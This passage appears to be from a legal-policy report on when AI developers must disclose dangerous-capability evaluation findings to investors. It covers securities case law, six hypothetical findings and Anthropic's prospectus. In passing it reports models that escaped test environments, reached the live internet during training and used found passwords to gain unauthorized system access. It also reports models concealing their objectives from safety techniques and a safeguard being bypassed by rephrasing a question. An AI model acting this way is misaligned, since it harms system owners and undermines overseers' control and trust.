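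The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. The Justice Department supported the investors, arguing that a warning that hides earlier incidents can mislead even when harm to the business is not nearly certain. On November 22, 2024, about two weeks after oral argument, the justices dismissed the appeal without deciding it. As Coyne explains in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, that left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but gave lower courts no further guidance. In February 2026 the district judge dismissed part of the investors' amended complaint and let the rest go ahead.

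Courts outside the Ninth Circuit may be more forgiving. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit said that companies use risk factors to warn investors about the future, not to describe what is happening now. Frontier developers based in California would be wise to assume that the Ninth Circuit's view applies to them.

### Fraud claims and prospectus claims

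Investors who sue over a misleading statement mostly rely on Rule 10b-5 or Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 covers only registration statements, but it is much harder on the company.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Those made in connection with trading in securities | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| Missing facts | Only those that make a statement misleading | Also those that SEC rules required the company to include |
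| State of mind | Intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness | No proof needed against the company |
| Reliance | Required, but courts usually presume it for widely traded shares | Usually not required |
| Loss | Investors must show that the deception caused it | Defendants must show that something else caused it |
| Who can sue | Buyers or sellers of the securities | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |

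Under both provisions, the misstated or missing fact must be material. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves against a Section 11 claim by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot use this defense.

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over statements made outside SEC filings. Those suing Facebook cited its terms for users, an interview with chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress. Investors could presumably also sue over a system card or a blog post about safety.

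Proving intent is often the hardest part of a fraud claim. Before investors can obtain internal documents, they generally have to allege facts that make an intent to deceive at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. The Ninth Circuit noted that carelessness is not fraud, even when it amounts to "a head-scratching mistake".

### One finding, four responses

Suppose a publicly traded developer sells one main model. Its biologists test a version without safeguards and find that it can guide a novice through most of the steps needed to make a known pathogen. With safeguards on, users get useful help in 2 of 100 attempts. The chief executive has read both results. Assume the first result is material, although in practice that would depend on its likely effect on the business.

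Under *Macquarie*, investors cannot sue for fraud if the company says nothing at all about the subject. The SEC could still bring a case if Item 105 or Item 303 required the company to discuss the risk in its annual report, and for a reporting violation it would not have to prove an intent to deceive. If the company left the same required information out of a prospectus, investors who bought in that offering could sue under Section 11. They would have to show that an item required the information, which is easier for a general warning about the risk than for the test result. Complete silence is also hard to keep up, since a listed company has to describe its products and risks.

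The statement "Our safeguards are effective" is probably the hardest of the three to attack, because the 2-in-100 result supports it and the word "safeguards" suggests there is something to guard against. A court might also treat "effective" as puffery, praise too vague for investors to rely on. The statement would be much easier to attack if the company had another report showing that testers routinely got past the safeguards. Investors could then argue under *Omnicare* that the company had left out what it knew about the basis for its opinion. Under Rule 10b-5, they would also have to show that whoever made the statement knew about that report or was deliberately reckless.

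"Our testing found no meaningful risk" is the legally riskiest statement for the company to make. The company could argue that "meaningful" expresses an opinion and that the statement described the model as sold. That defense might work if the surrounding text made clear that the statement covered only tests with safeguards on. Otherwise, a reasonable investor would probably take "our testing" to mean all the company's tests, and the omitted result would make the statement a half-truth under either provision.

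Liability for fraud would depend partly on who made the statement. In 2017 a Facebook spokesperson told a reporter that the company's investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing". The Ninth Circuit threw out the fraud claim based on that remark because investors had alleged only that the spokesperson should have known it was false. A press officer who had never seen the biology results might escape liability for the same reason, but the chief executive in this example would not. In a prospectus, the speaker's ignorance would not protect the company.

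Suppose a company warns in its risk factors that its models "could have capabilities that help people develop weapons" when it already knows that one of them does. In the Ninth Circuit, that warning could well be misleading under Rule 10b-5, and Section 11 would apply if it appeared in a prospectus. The result might differ if the company instead warned that "someone could use our models to develop weapons", because it could reply that nobody had done so. Investors would answer that this wording still made the danger sound more remote than the company knew it to be. *Facebook* doesn't settle the point, because outsiders in that case had actually misused the data before the company filed its report, whereas here there has only been a test.

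Even a clearly misleading statement might not lead to a successful fraud suit. Suppose investors bought at $50, then a newspaper revealed the biology results on the same day the company missed its sales forecast, and the price fell to $44. They could recover only the part of the $6 loss that they could link to the deception. If the price never fell, they would have no case, however dangerous the model was. A federal law that shields some forward-looking statements from private lawsuits could also protect carefully qualified predictions, but not known facts presented as possibilities or statements made in an initial public offering.

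### Private companies

A presentation by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that Rule 10b-5 applies to the purchase or sale of "any security", so it covers shares in private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million partly through false statements about what its technology could do. An AI developer that lied to a venture fund about its evaluations could face a similar case.

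Most of the other duties do not apply to a private company. It files no annual report, so Items 105 and 303 do not cover it, and without a registration statement there is no Section 11 claim. If a fund asks whether any model has crossed a danger threshold, the company can decline to answer, but it cannot say "none has" if its staff believe one probably has. Investors can also protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring the company to promise that it has disclosed all serious safety findings.

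Suing is harder in one respect for investors who buy shares in a private funding round, because they generally have to prove that they relied on a false statement. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance because the statement affected the market price. But a fund that asked about safety and kept the emails may find reliance fairly easy to prove.

Employees are in a weaker position because most have little power to negotiate for information. Private AI companies sometimes arrange for them to sell shares to investors or back to the company. If the company is the buyer, it must disclose the material facts it knows or refrain from buying. Undisclosed bad news about safety would rarely give a selling employee a claim, since someone who sold before the price fell has lost nothing. Undisclosed evidence that a model was much more capable than outsiders realized could give the employee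 a claim, since the shares may have sold for too little.

### Lawsuits over AI safety statements

As of early December 2026, no investor lawsuit or ruling appears to address what a frontier developer said, or failed to say, about a dangerous-capability evaluation. Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counted 87 securities class actions with AI-related claims from 2021 through March 2026. In 67, investors complained about demand for AI products or the revenue they would bring in, and in 37 they alleged that companies had exaggerated their AI's abilities. None of the cases it describes concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The count excludes derivative suits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf.

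The closest case on undisclosed test results involves Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons detectors for security checkpoints. According to CRA, investors alleged that a public report on how well the detectors worked differed from a private version Evolv had received, and that Evolv had hidden its role in shaping the public one. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reported that the company agreed in April 2026 to settle claims about its testing and several other matters for that amount. The settlement was about 9% of the investors' estimate of the maximum damages. A developer with a reassuring public system card and an alarming internal one would face a very similar accusation, although a settlement sets no precedent.

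In March 2025 a Michigan judge ruled on statements by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) reports that investors could not sue over the claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver", because they had alleged that the cars drove erratically but had not compared them with human drivers. They could sue over a claim that the cars kept "the human out of the loop", because humans were involved in operating them. So a specific claim about how a system works may be riskier than a broad claim that it is safe.

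The judge also let investors pursue claims about how Cruise described a 2023 accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025). In February 2026, the judge dismissed all remaining claims against Cruise's parent GM and its officers, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers. Investors were still seeking permission to sue as a class that spring, as Kim (2026) reported in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*.

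More suits seem likely, partly because plaintiffs will have more evidence. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that the records companies must keep under these laws can be compared with what they tell investors.

Non-investors have already sued over frontier AI safety. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November for four nonprofits, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's unfair competition law. It describes AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked an outside platform. The nonprofits want a court order and do not have to show that any shareholder lost money.

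## How the test would classify six evaluation findings

No court has ruled on whether a dangerous-capability finding is material, so any classification of one is a prediction based on cases about mergers, drugs and software bugs. The SEC does not appear to have an AI-specific standard. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), an article in the law and technology journal WJLTA, called for the agency to develop one through staff comments on companies' filings.

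Suppose a listed company sells only AI. It expects revenue of $40 billion next year, including $3 billion a quarter from a new flagship model that goes on sale in January. These numbers are invented, and revenue is only a rough guide to what shares are worth, but they make the findings easier to compare and keep the focus on the company's finances, as the investor test does. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) defends that focus, arguing that AI disclosure should be based on consequences for a company's operations, customers or results, and not on "an abstract AI capability".

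### A biological-weapons threshold delays a release

In November the company's biologists conclude that the flagship model has crossed its threshold for biological weapons. Management delays the launch from January to April so that engineers can build safeguards.

Management has already decided on the delay, so its likelihood is close to 100%. The delay will cost about $3 billion, or 7.5% of next year's revenue. Much of that money probably can't be recovered later, because developers now replace their best models every few months and the flagship will have less time on the market before a better model arrives. Customers might also sign up with a rival while they wait.

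Developers' own policies make this kind of delay fairly likely. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the protections.

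Investors would already know that the company tests for biological risks, but not that the flagship model had crossed the threshold or that its launch date had changed. Some investors are looking for this kind of information. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella for *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that investors should watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

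The delay is therefore almost certainly material. The reason for it is probably material too, so announcing only the new date would probably not be enough. A biological-weapons finding suggests that later, more capable models will need similar work, and that the April date depends on unfinished safeguards. Investors could infer much less about the next model if the delay were caused by a late data center.

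The answer would be different if the company had never given a date and analysts had assumed a spring launch, because an April release would not change their forecasts.

### The same threshold, with safeguards ready on time

If the engineers finish early and the flagship launches in January as planned, the biology result is the same, but the company no longer loses $3 billion. That leaves the cost of the safeguards and the chance that they fail.

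Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, so it could lose some business.

A failure could be worse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that traced the order to researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor, but it still lost its two newest products for a time.

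Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year, and there is a 2% chance that a similar order takes the flagship off the market for a quarter. The expected cost is $200 million plus 2% of $3 billion, or $260 million, which is 0.65% of revenue. Investors would also probably read about the finding in the system card on launch day. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model, as Cooley notes, so a company could not easily stay silent about its safety for long.

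On these numbers the finding is probably immaterial. The best counterargument comes from the Google+ case, *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over a flaw that Google had already fixed. When Alphabet asked for a rehearing, it complained that companies would now have to disclose problems they had already solved. But a court could reasonably distinguish the two cases, because Google fixed its flaw after years of exposure, whereas the AI company found its problem before any customer used the model.

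A test showing that the safeguards sometimes fail would change the classification. If that result raised the chance of three months off the market from 2% to 30%, the expected cost would rise to $1.1 billion, or 2.75% of revenue.

### A dangerous capability in an internal model

The company also trains a model that only its own researchers use, and discovers that the model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The company has no sales of this model to lose, but someone could steal it, or it could damage another company's systems and prompt regulators to intervene. Securing the model could also slow the research that leads to the next product.

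OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model that reaches the Critical threshold during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused internal work on Astra, which was still unreleased, where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

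Suppose there is a 10% chance that similar restrictions delay the flagship by a quarter. The expected cost is then $300 million, or 0.75% of revenue. Investors probably know almost nothing about the internal model, since it has had no launch or system card, so nearly any detail would be new to them. But new information must also be important to be material, and an effect this small and indirect probably isn't.

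This is the least certain of the six classifications because it depends heavily on what the company uses the model for. If the model does a large share of the company's research, restricting it might make a delay 60% likely. The expected cost would then be $1.8 billion, or 4.5% of revenue, and the finding would probably be material.

The finding could also be material because it shows how capable the model is. An internal model far ahead of anything on sale might matter to investors before it had earned anything, as the drilling result did in *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, and a dangerous-capability evaluation could be the first evidence of that lead.

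### A test that cannot rule the capability out

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By September 1, it had concluded that the model had reached it. An inconclusive result can be an early sign of a conclusive one, and someone who knew about the first result could have made a decent guess at the second. OpenAI made the inconclusive result public, but another company might keep such a result private.

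Two months before launch, the company's biologists get an ambiguous result for the flagship. They think there is a 50% chance that further tests will confirm the capability, which would delay the launch by a quarter. The expected cost is $1.5 billion, or 3.75% of revenue. After *Matrixx*, the company can't dismiss the result just because it is uncertain.

A closer precedent involves an undisclosed laboratory study. According to Midpage's *Carl Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals*, Arena was developing a weight-loss drug when early results from a cancer study in rats showed several kinds of tumor. The company believed the cause of the tumors did not apply to humans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demanded follow-up tests and a report every two months, but in 2009 Arena publicly promoted the drug's safety and its chances of approval. Courthouse News reported that the shares allegedly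 fell 40% in a day when the rat study came out.

The Ninth Circuit let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2016. By then, independent pathologists had found that Arena had overreported the tumors, and the FDA had approved the drug. The law firm Orrick's blog post *Ninth Circuit Smells a Rat and Reinstates Claim* explains that a company that promotes test results in support of approval must also disclose negative results, even if it reasonably thinks the concerns are unfounded. So an alarming result can be material even if it later turns out to be largely wrong.

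In Judge Tashima's 2018 opinion in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics*, another case about a weight-loss drug, the Ninth Circuit held that investors had plausibly alleged that an announcement was misleading. The law firm Goodwin explains that Orexigen had not disclosed that its promising interim study results were unreliable. An AI company that announces an early, reassuring evaluation could face the same complaint.

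Cooley's *In re Nektar Therapeutics* (2022) describes investors' failed claim that a drug company had relied on outlier data in its interim results. The investors could not say what the trial would have shown without the outlier, or why the difference would have mattered. Investors suing over an AI evaluation would often have the same trouble, because they would have to explain what a better test would have found.

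Vague thresholds make that even harder. After one of OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as "High". One expert thought Critical might require a more severe type of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the attack did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

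The ambiguous result is probably material, though not by much, because it carries a 50% chance of losing a quarter's sales. If the biologists thought the test was poor and put the chance of confirmation at 5%, the expected cost would be $150 million and the result probably would not be material. The result would also matter less if the company had already decided to treat the flagship as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, because the schedule would include the safeguards regardless of the test results.

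### A containment failure and a halt in training

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached the live internet during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months. The pause ended on October 1, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company now contains its models.

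OpenAI was a private company, so suppose the same thing had happened at the listed company, a few months before its flagship went on sale.

Investors would have to judge the halt when it began, before anyone knew how long it would last. OpenAI had promised to resume only after it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing. If there was a 70% chance of a two-week delay and a 30% chance of a 13-week delay, the average delay would be 5.3 weeks, which would cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion, or 3% of revenue. The halt looks minor in hindsight because an 11-day delay to the launch would cost about $360 million, or 0.9% of revenue.

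A halt also sets a company back in ways other than delaying a launch. After its first pause, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the extra security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Its largest planned training run of the period stayed on hold until August 28. The company also described pausing as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

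Some market evidence suggests that investors care about slowdowns. On September 14, shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 11.2% after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call to slow AI development. In *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (Chan, 2026), a Morningstar analyst suggested that investors feared new regulation, and perhaps also that more examples of models escaping control would slow development. But that same weekend Altman had ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, which could easily have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders by itself. The fall also came before the September 20 incident, so it cannot show how investors would have reacted to that incident.

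The halt would probably have been material on the day management ordered it. The containment failure alone has a weaker case for materiality, since a short escape that harms nobody and interrupts nothing has little effect on sales. A halt that covered only a few small experiments would probably be immaterial too.

The company's earlier public statements would also matter. OpenAI had said that it expected to have to "hit pause" again, so a third halt of similar length might not surprise anyone. By contrast, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. If those safeguards had then failed, Anthropic's investors would have had more to reconsider than OpenAI's.

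### A leap in finding software flaws

Finally, suppose the company learns that its flagship model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Attackers would want that ability, and so would any company trying to fix the flaws in its software before attackers find them.

Astra had roughly this ability when OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and it was the first to reach the Critical threshold. A limited group of organizations got access first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a smaller group of testers.

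Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by September 11 demand for Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Most of those subscribers presumably wanted Astra for things other than hacking, so the demand is weak evidence of what its hacking ability was worth. But OpenAI evidently thought there was a market for that ability. In November it announced a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* news page lists as a product.

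Suppose there is a 60% chance that a security product based on the flagship brings in $5 billion next year. The expected gain is $3 billion, or 7.5% of revenue, which is as large as the loss from the delayed launch. If investors don't yet know about the ability, the finding is probably material.

The finding would stop being material if rivals' models already had the same ability. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic argued that competitors' models could find the same flaws. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. If they were right, investors would learn very little from the discovery that one more model had it.

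### When danger is good news

The software finding is material mainly because customers would pay for the capability, a reason unrelated to how much harm it could cause. In the biological finding whose safeguards were ready on time, the model could help a novice make a pathogen. That ability could easily be the more dangerous of the two, but it has few lawful buyers and the company can block it fairly cheaply. The investor test would probably classify the hacking ability as material but not the biological one.

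Even when a finding is material under the test, investors may care mostly about what the security product can do, how much it will earn and whether the government might restrict it. They have much less reason to care which hospitals or power companies run the software that the model can break into.

A finding can also be material even if its expected good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose the hacking ability is equally likely to add $6 billion in sales or to cost $6 billion because the government bans the model. The expected effect is zero, but a reasonable investor would want to know that the company could gain or lose that much.

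### Warnings investors have already heard

A company accused of hiding a finding would probably point to everything it had already said about AI risk. Anthropic could point to a lot, because public warnings have long been part of its brand, as State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. Next to that, a high score on a virology test does not seem very revealing. The company could compare it to the chairman's other job in *TSC*, which added little to what shareholders already knew.

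Companies seem to treat general warnings as enough. Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' filings before and after AI incidents. Where filings disclosed an incident's risk, they had mostly done so before the incident, and few changed substantially afterwards. But what companies chose to write doesn't show that investors had nothing to learn from the incidents.

The counter-argument is that a specific finding adds information, because a general warning leaves investors to guess which model will have the problem, when, and what it will cost. Suppose the company's past warnings had led investors to expect a 20% chance of a three-month delay to the flagship, and the biologists' finding raises that to 90%. The expected loss rises from $600 million to $2.7 billion, and the $2.1 billion increase is more than 5% of revenue.

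Investors do react to specifics in other contexts. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026) reported that doubts about $20 billion of OpenAI's revenue unsettled AI stocks in October 2026. Investors must have known that a private company's widely quoted revenue figure might be unreliable, but they still reacted to doubts about a particular figure.

The counter-argument seems right when a finding concerns a particular product and a particular date. It also fits the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Amalgamated Bank, et al v. Facebook, Inc., et al* (2023), in which a general warning did not protect the company. It is less convincing when the earlier warning was specific. If the company had announced that it expected the flagship to cross the threshold and would probably need until April, investors might already have put the chance of a delay at 85%. A finding that raised it to 90% would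 add only $150 million to the expected loss.

### The same finding at a larger company

If the same AI business were part of a conglomerate that expects revenue of $400 billion, the model and test results would be the same, but every effect would be a tenth as large relative to the whole company.

| Finding | Expected effect | Company that sells only AI | Conglomerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold crossed, launch delayed | −$3 billion | 7.5%: almost certainly material | 0.75%: could go either way |
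| Threshold crossed, launch on time | −$260 million | 0.65%: probably immaterial | 0.07%: immaterial |
| Dangerous internal model | −$300 million | 0.75%: probably immaterial | 0.08%: immaterial |
| Capability not ruled out | −$1.5 billion | 3.75%: probably material | 0.38%: probably immaterial |
| Training halt | −$1.2 billion | 3%: probably material | 0.3%: probably immaterial |
| Leap in finding software flaws | +$3 billion | 7.5%: probably material | 0.75%: could go either way |

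Percentages alone can't settle whether a finding is material, as the SEC's staff warned in 1999. The delay and the software finding could still be material at a conglomerate, even though its flagship model brings in little money so far, because the company may have told investors that its future depends on AI and analysts may follow the model's launch date closely.

A problem in a small business can also spread to the rest of the company. Google+ presumably wasn't vital to Alphabet's income, since Google chose to shut down the consumer version. But according to Midpage's *State of Rhode Island v. Alphabet*, Google's legal and policy staff had warned executives that disclosing the Google+ flaw would bring regulatory scrutiny and testimony before Congress. If an AI finding threatened a conglomerate's cloud contracts or its standing with regulators, the figures in the last column would be much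 too low.

Materiality depends on a company's kind of business as well as its size. On September 14, when SoftBank's shares fell after the calls for a slowdown, Nvidia lost more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. An industry-wide halt in training could therefore hurt shareholders of a company that sells only AI but benefit those of a conglomerate paying for a large AI program.

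## What companies file about AI risk, and proposals to require more

### Anthropic's prospectus

Of the developers with listed shares, Anthropic is the most like the invented company that sells only AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages were risk factors. Investors can sue over errors in a prospectus, so these pages are better evidence of what a developer's lawyers think investors need to know about dangerous capabilities than a blog post would be.

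ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic attributed this concern to people inside the company and to outside researchers and policymakers. It also warned that AI systems might take harmful actions on their own, either because they were misaligned (their goals differed from what people intended) or because they were trying to preserve themselves. It called its safeguards against misuse "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around them.

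Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so the company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the next model. Nolan also reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic told investors that it may therefore get worse at measuring alignment. That warning partly concerns evaluations, because a reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model might be hiding something.

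Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This matters to investors because the company might have to pay for harm to the public that insurance doesn't cover.

### Kinds of risk and specific results

Most of these warnings describe kinds of risk. Anthropic went further on weapons, writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Investors accused Alphabet and Facebook of describing events that had already happened as mere possibilities, and Anthropic's wording avoids this.

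It also sounds firmer than Anthropic's September system card, which concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, because "meaningful assistance" is a different standard from the threshold. But a company has good reason to word its prospectus more strongly, because investors who lose money can sue over a warning that was too weak and would rarely have a claim over one that was too strong.

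Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The financial risk is fairly clear, since the owners of those systems could sue and regulators could investigate.

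The passages that journalists quoted contain no test scores and do not match particular models to particular thresholds. An investor cannot tell from the words "have demonstrated" whether a model helps a science graduate make a known weapon or replaces the experts needed to develop a new one. That difference could affect how long the next launch takes. However, Anthropic had already published many of its scores in system cards, so they were part of the total mix of information, and repeating them would probably have added little. That defense would not work for an unpublished result about a model still in training, but Item 105 would probably still require only a description of the risk.

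In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the prospectus was too mild, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The complaint about costs matters most under an investor test. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If Anthropic would hold back a profitable model longer than a rival would, a dangerous-capability finding is more likely to cost its shareholders money. Investors would then need to know how much profit the company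 is prepared to give up.

Delaying a launch could be expensive for Anthropic. Mills puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. If a delay removed $3 billion of revenue from that quarter and costs stayed the same, the company would lose about $1.2 billion. A real delay would save some computing costs, but a finding that delays a launch is easier to call material at a company with large fixed costs.

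### The offering and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic publicly amended the filing on November 2 but still left the number of shares and the price blank (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports*, 2026). On November 10, it began marketing 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). It sold them at $83, and they opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

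The 34% jump mostly shows that the banks set the price below what many people were willing to pay. It does not show that investors were indifferent to the warnings. The warnings had been public for more than three weeks, and Anthropic had been saying similar things for years, so buyers could already have taken them into account.

Now that Anthropic has completed its offering, buyers can sue under Section 11 over the final registration statement, though not over the October version. Anthropic used to choose when to publish a risk report, but it must now file periodic reports and consider, several times a year, whether its risk factors are still accurate.

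As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have made a public filing. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in the year, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The SEC lets companies submit drafts privately, but they must publish the filing at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares. Once OpenAI's filing is public, investors will be able to compare how two leading developers describe similar capabilities under the same rules.

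### Other companies' annual reports

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US public companies for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description.

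The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 reports of 50 companies, including ten of the largest US technology companies. On average, a report had 11 sentences on legal risks such as new regulations and lawsuits, 8 on competition, and 5 on harms to society, including cyberattacks, fraud and biased systems. Much of the language was generic, and the technology companies often attributed potential harms to other people's misuse of AI.

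None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous AI capabilities. The sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had all promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to adopt frameworks for managing such capabilities. Their silence may well have been lawful, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's and these companies are so large that even a serious finding might have been immaterial. The sample was also small, and a search for AI terms would miss a warning that didn't use them. Still, the study suggests that companies can promise to evaluate dangerous capabilities and mention nothing about them to shareholders.

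### Comparing filings with incidents

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues instead started from harms that had occurred and looked for them in companies' filings. They used three public databases to collect 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI had contributed to harm, and gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies involved in such incidents. They used Anthropic's Claude models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. They then compared samples with a human coder's judgments, which matched the main model's most of the time.

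The comparison covered the 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed an annual report beforehand and another periodic report afterwards. The researchers checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned about this type of harm in its filings before and after the incident. In another incident that month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings.

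In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security vulnerabilities, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the information people rely on, and concentration of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

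A company that discloses many risks will match some incidents by chance, so the researchers randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for about 29% of social system harms, but they did so for 1%.

The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure of social system harms barely changed, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024.

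Cyberattacks and weapons were among the better-covered risk types. Companies have a strong financial reason to warn that criminals could use AI to attack them, and Baker Hughes, an energy technology company in the sample studied by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, did so. Such a warning could count as disclosure of this risk type without revealing anything about what the company's own models can do.

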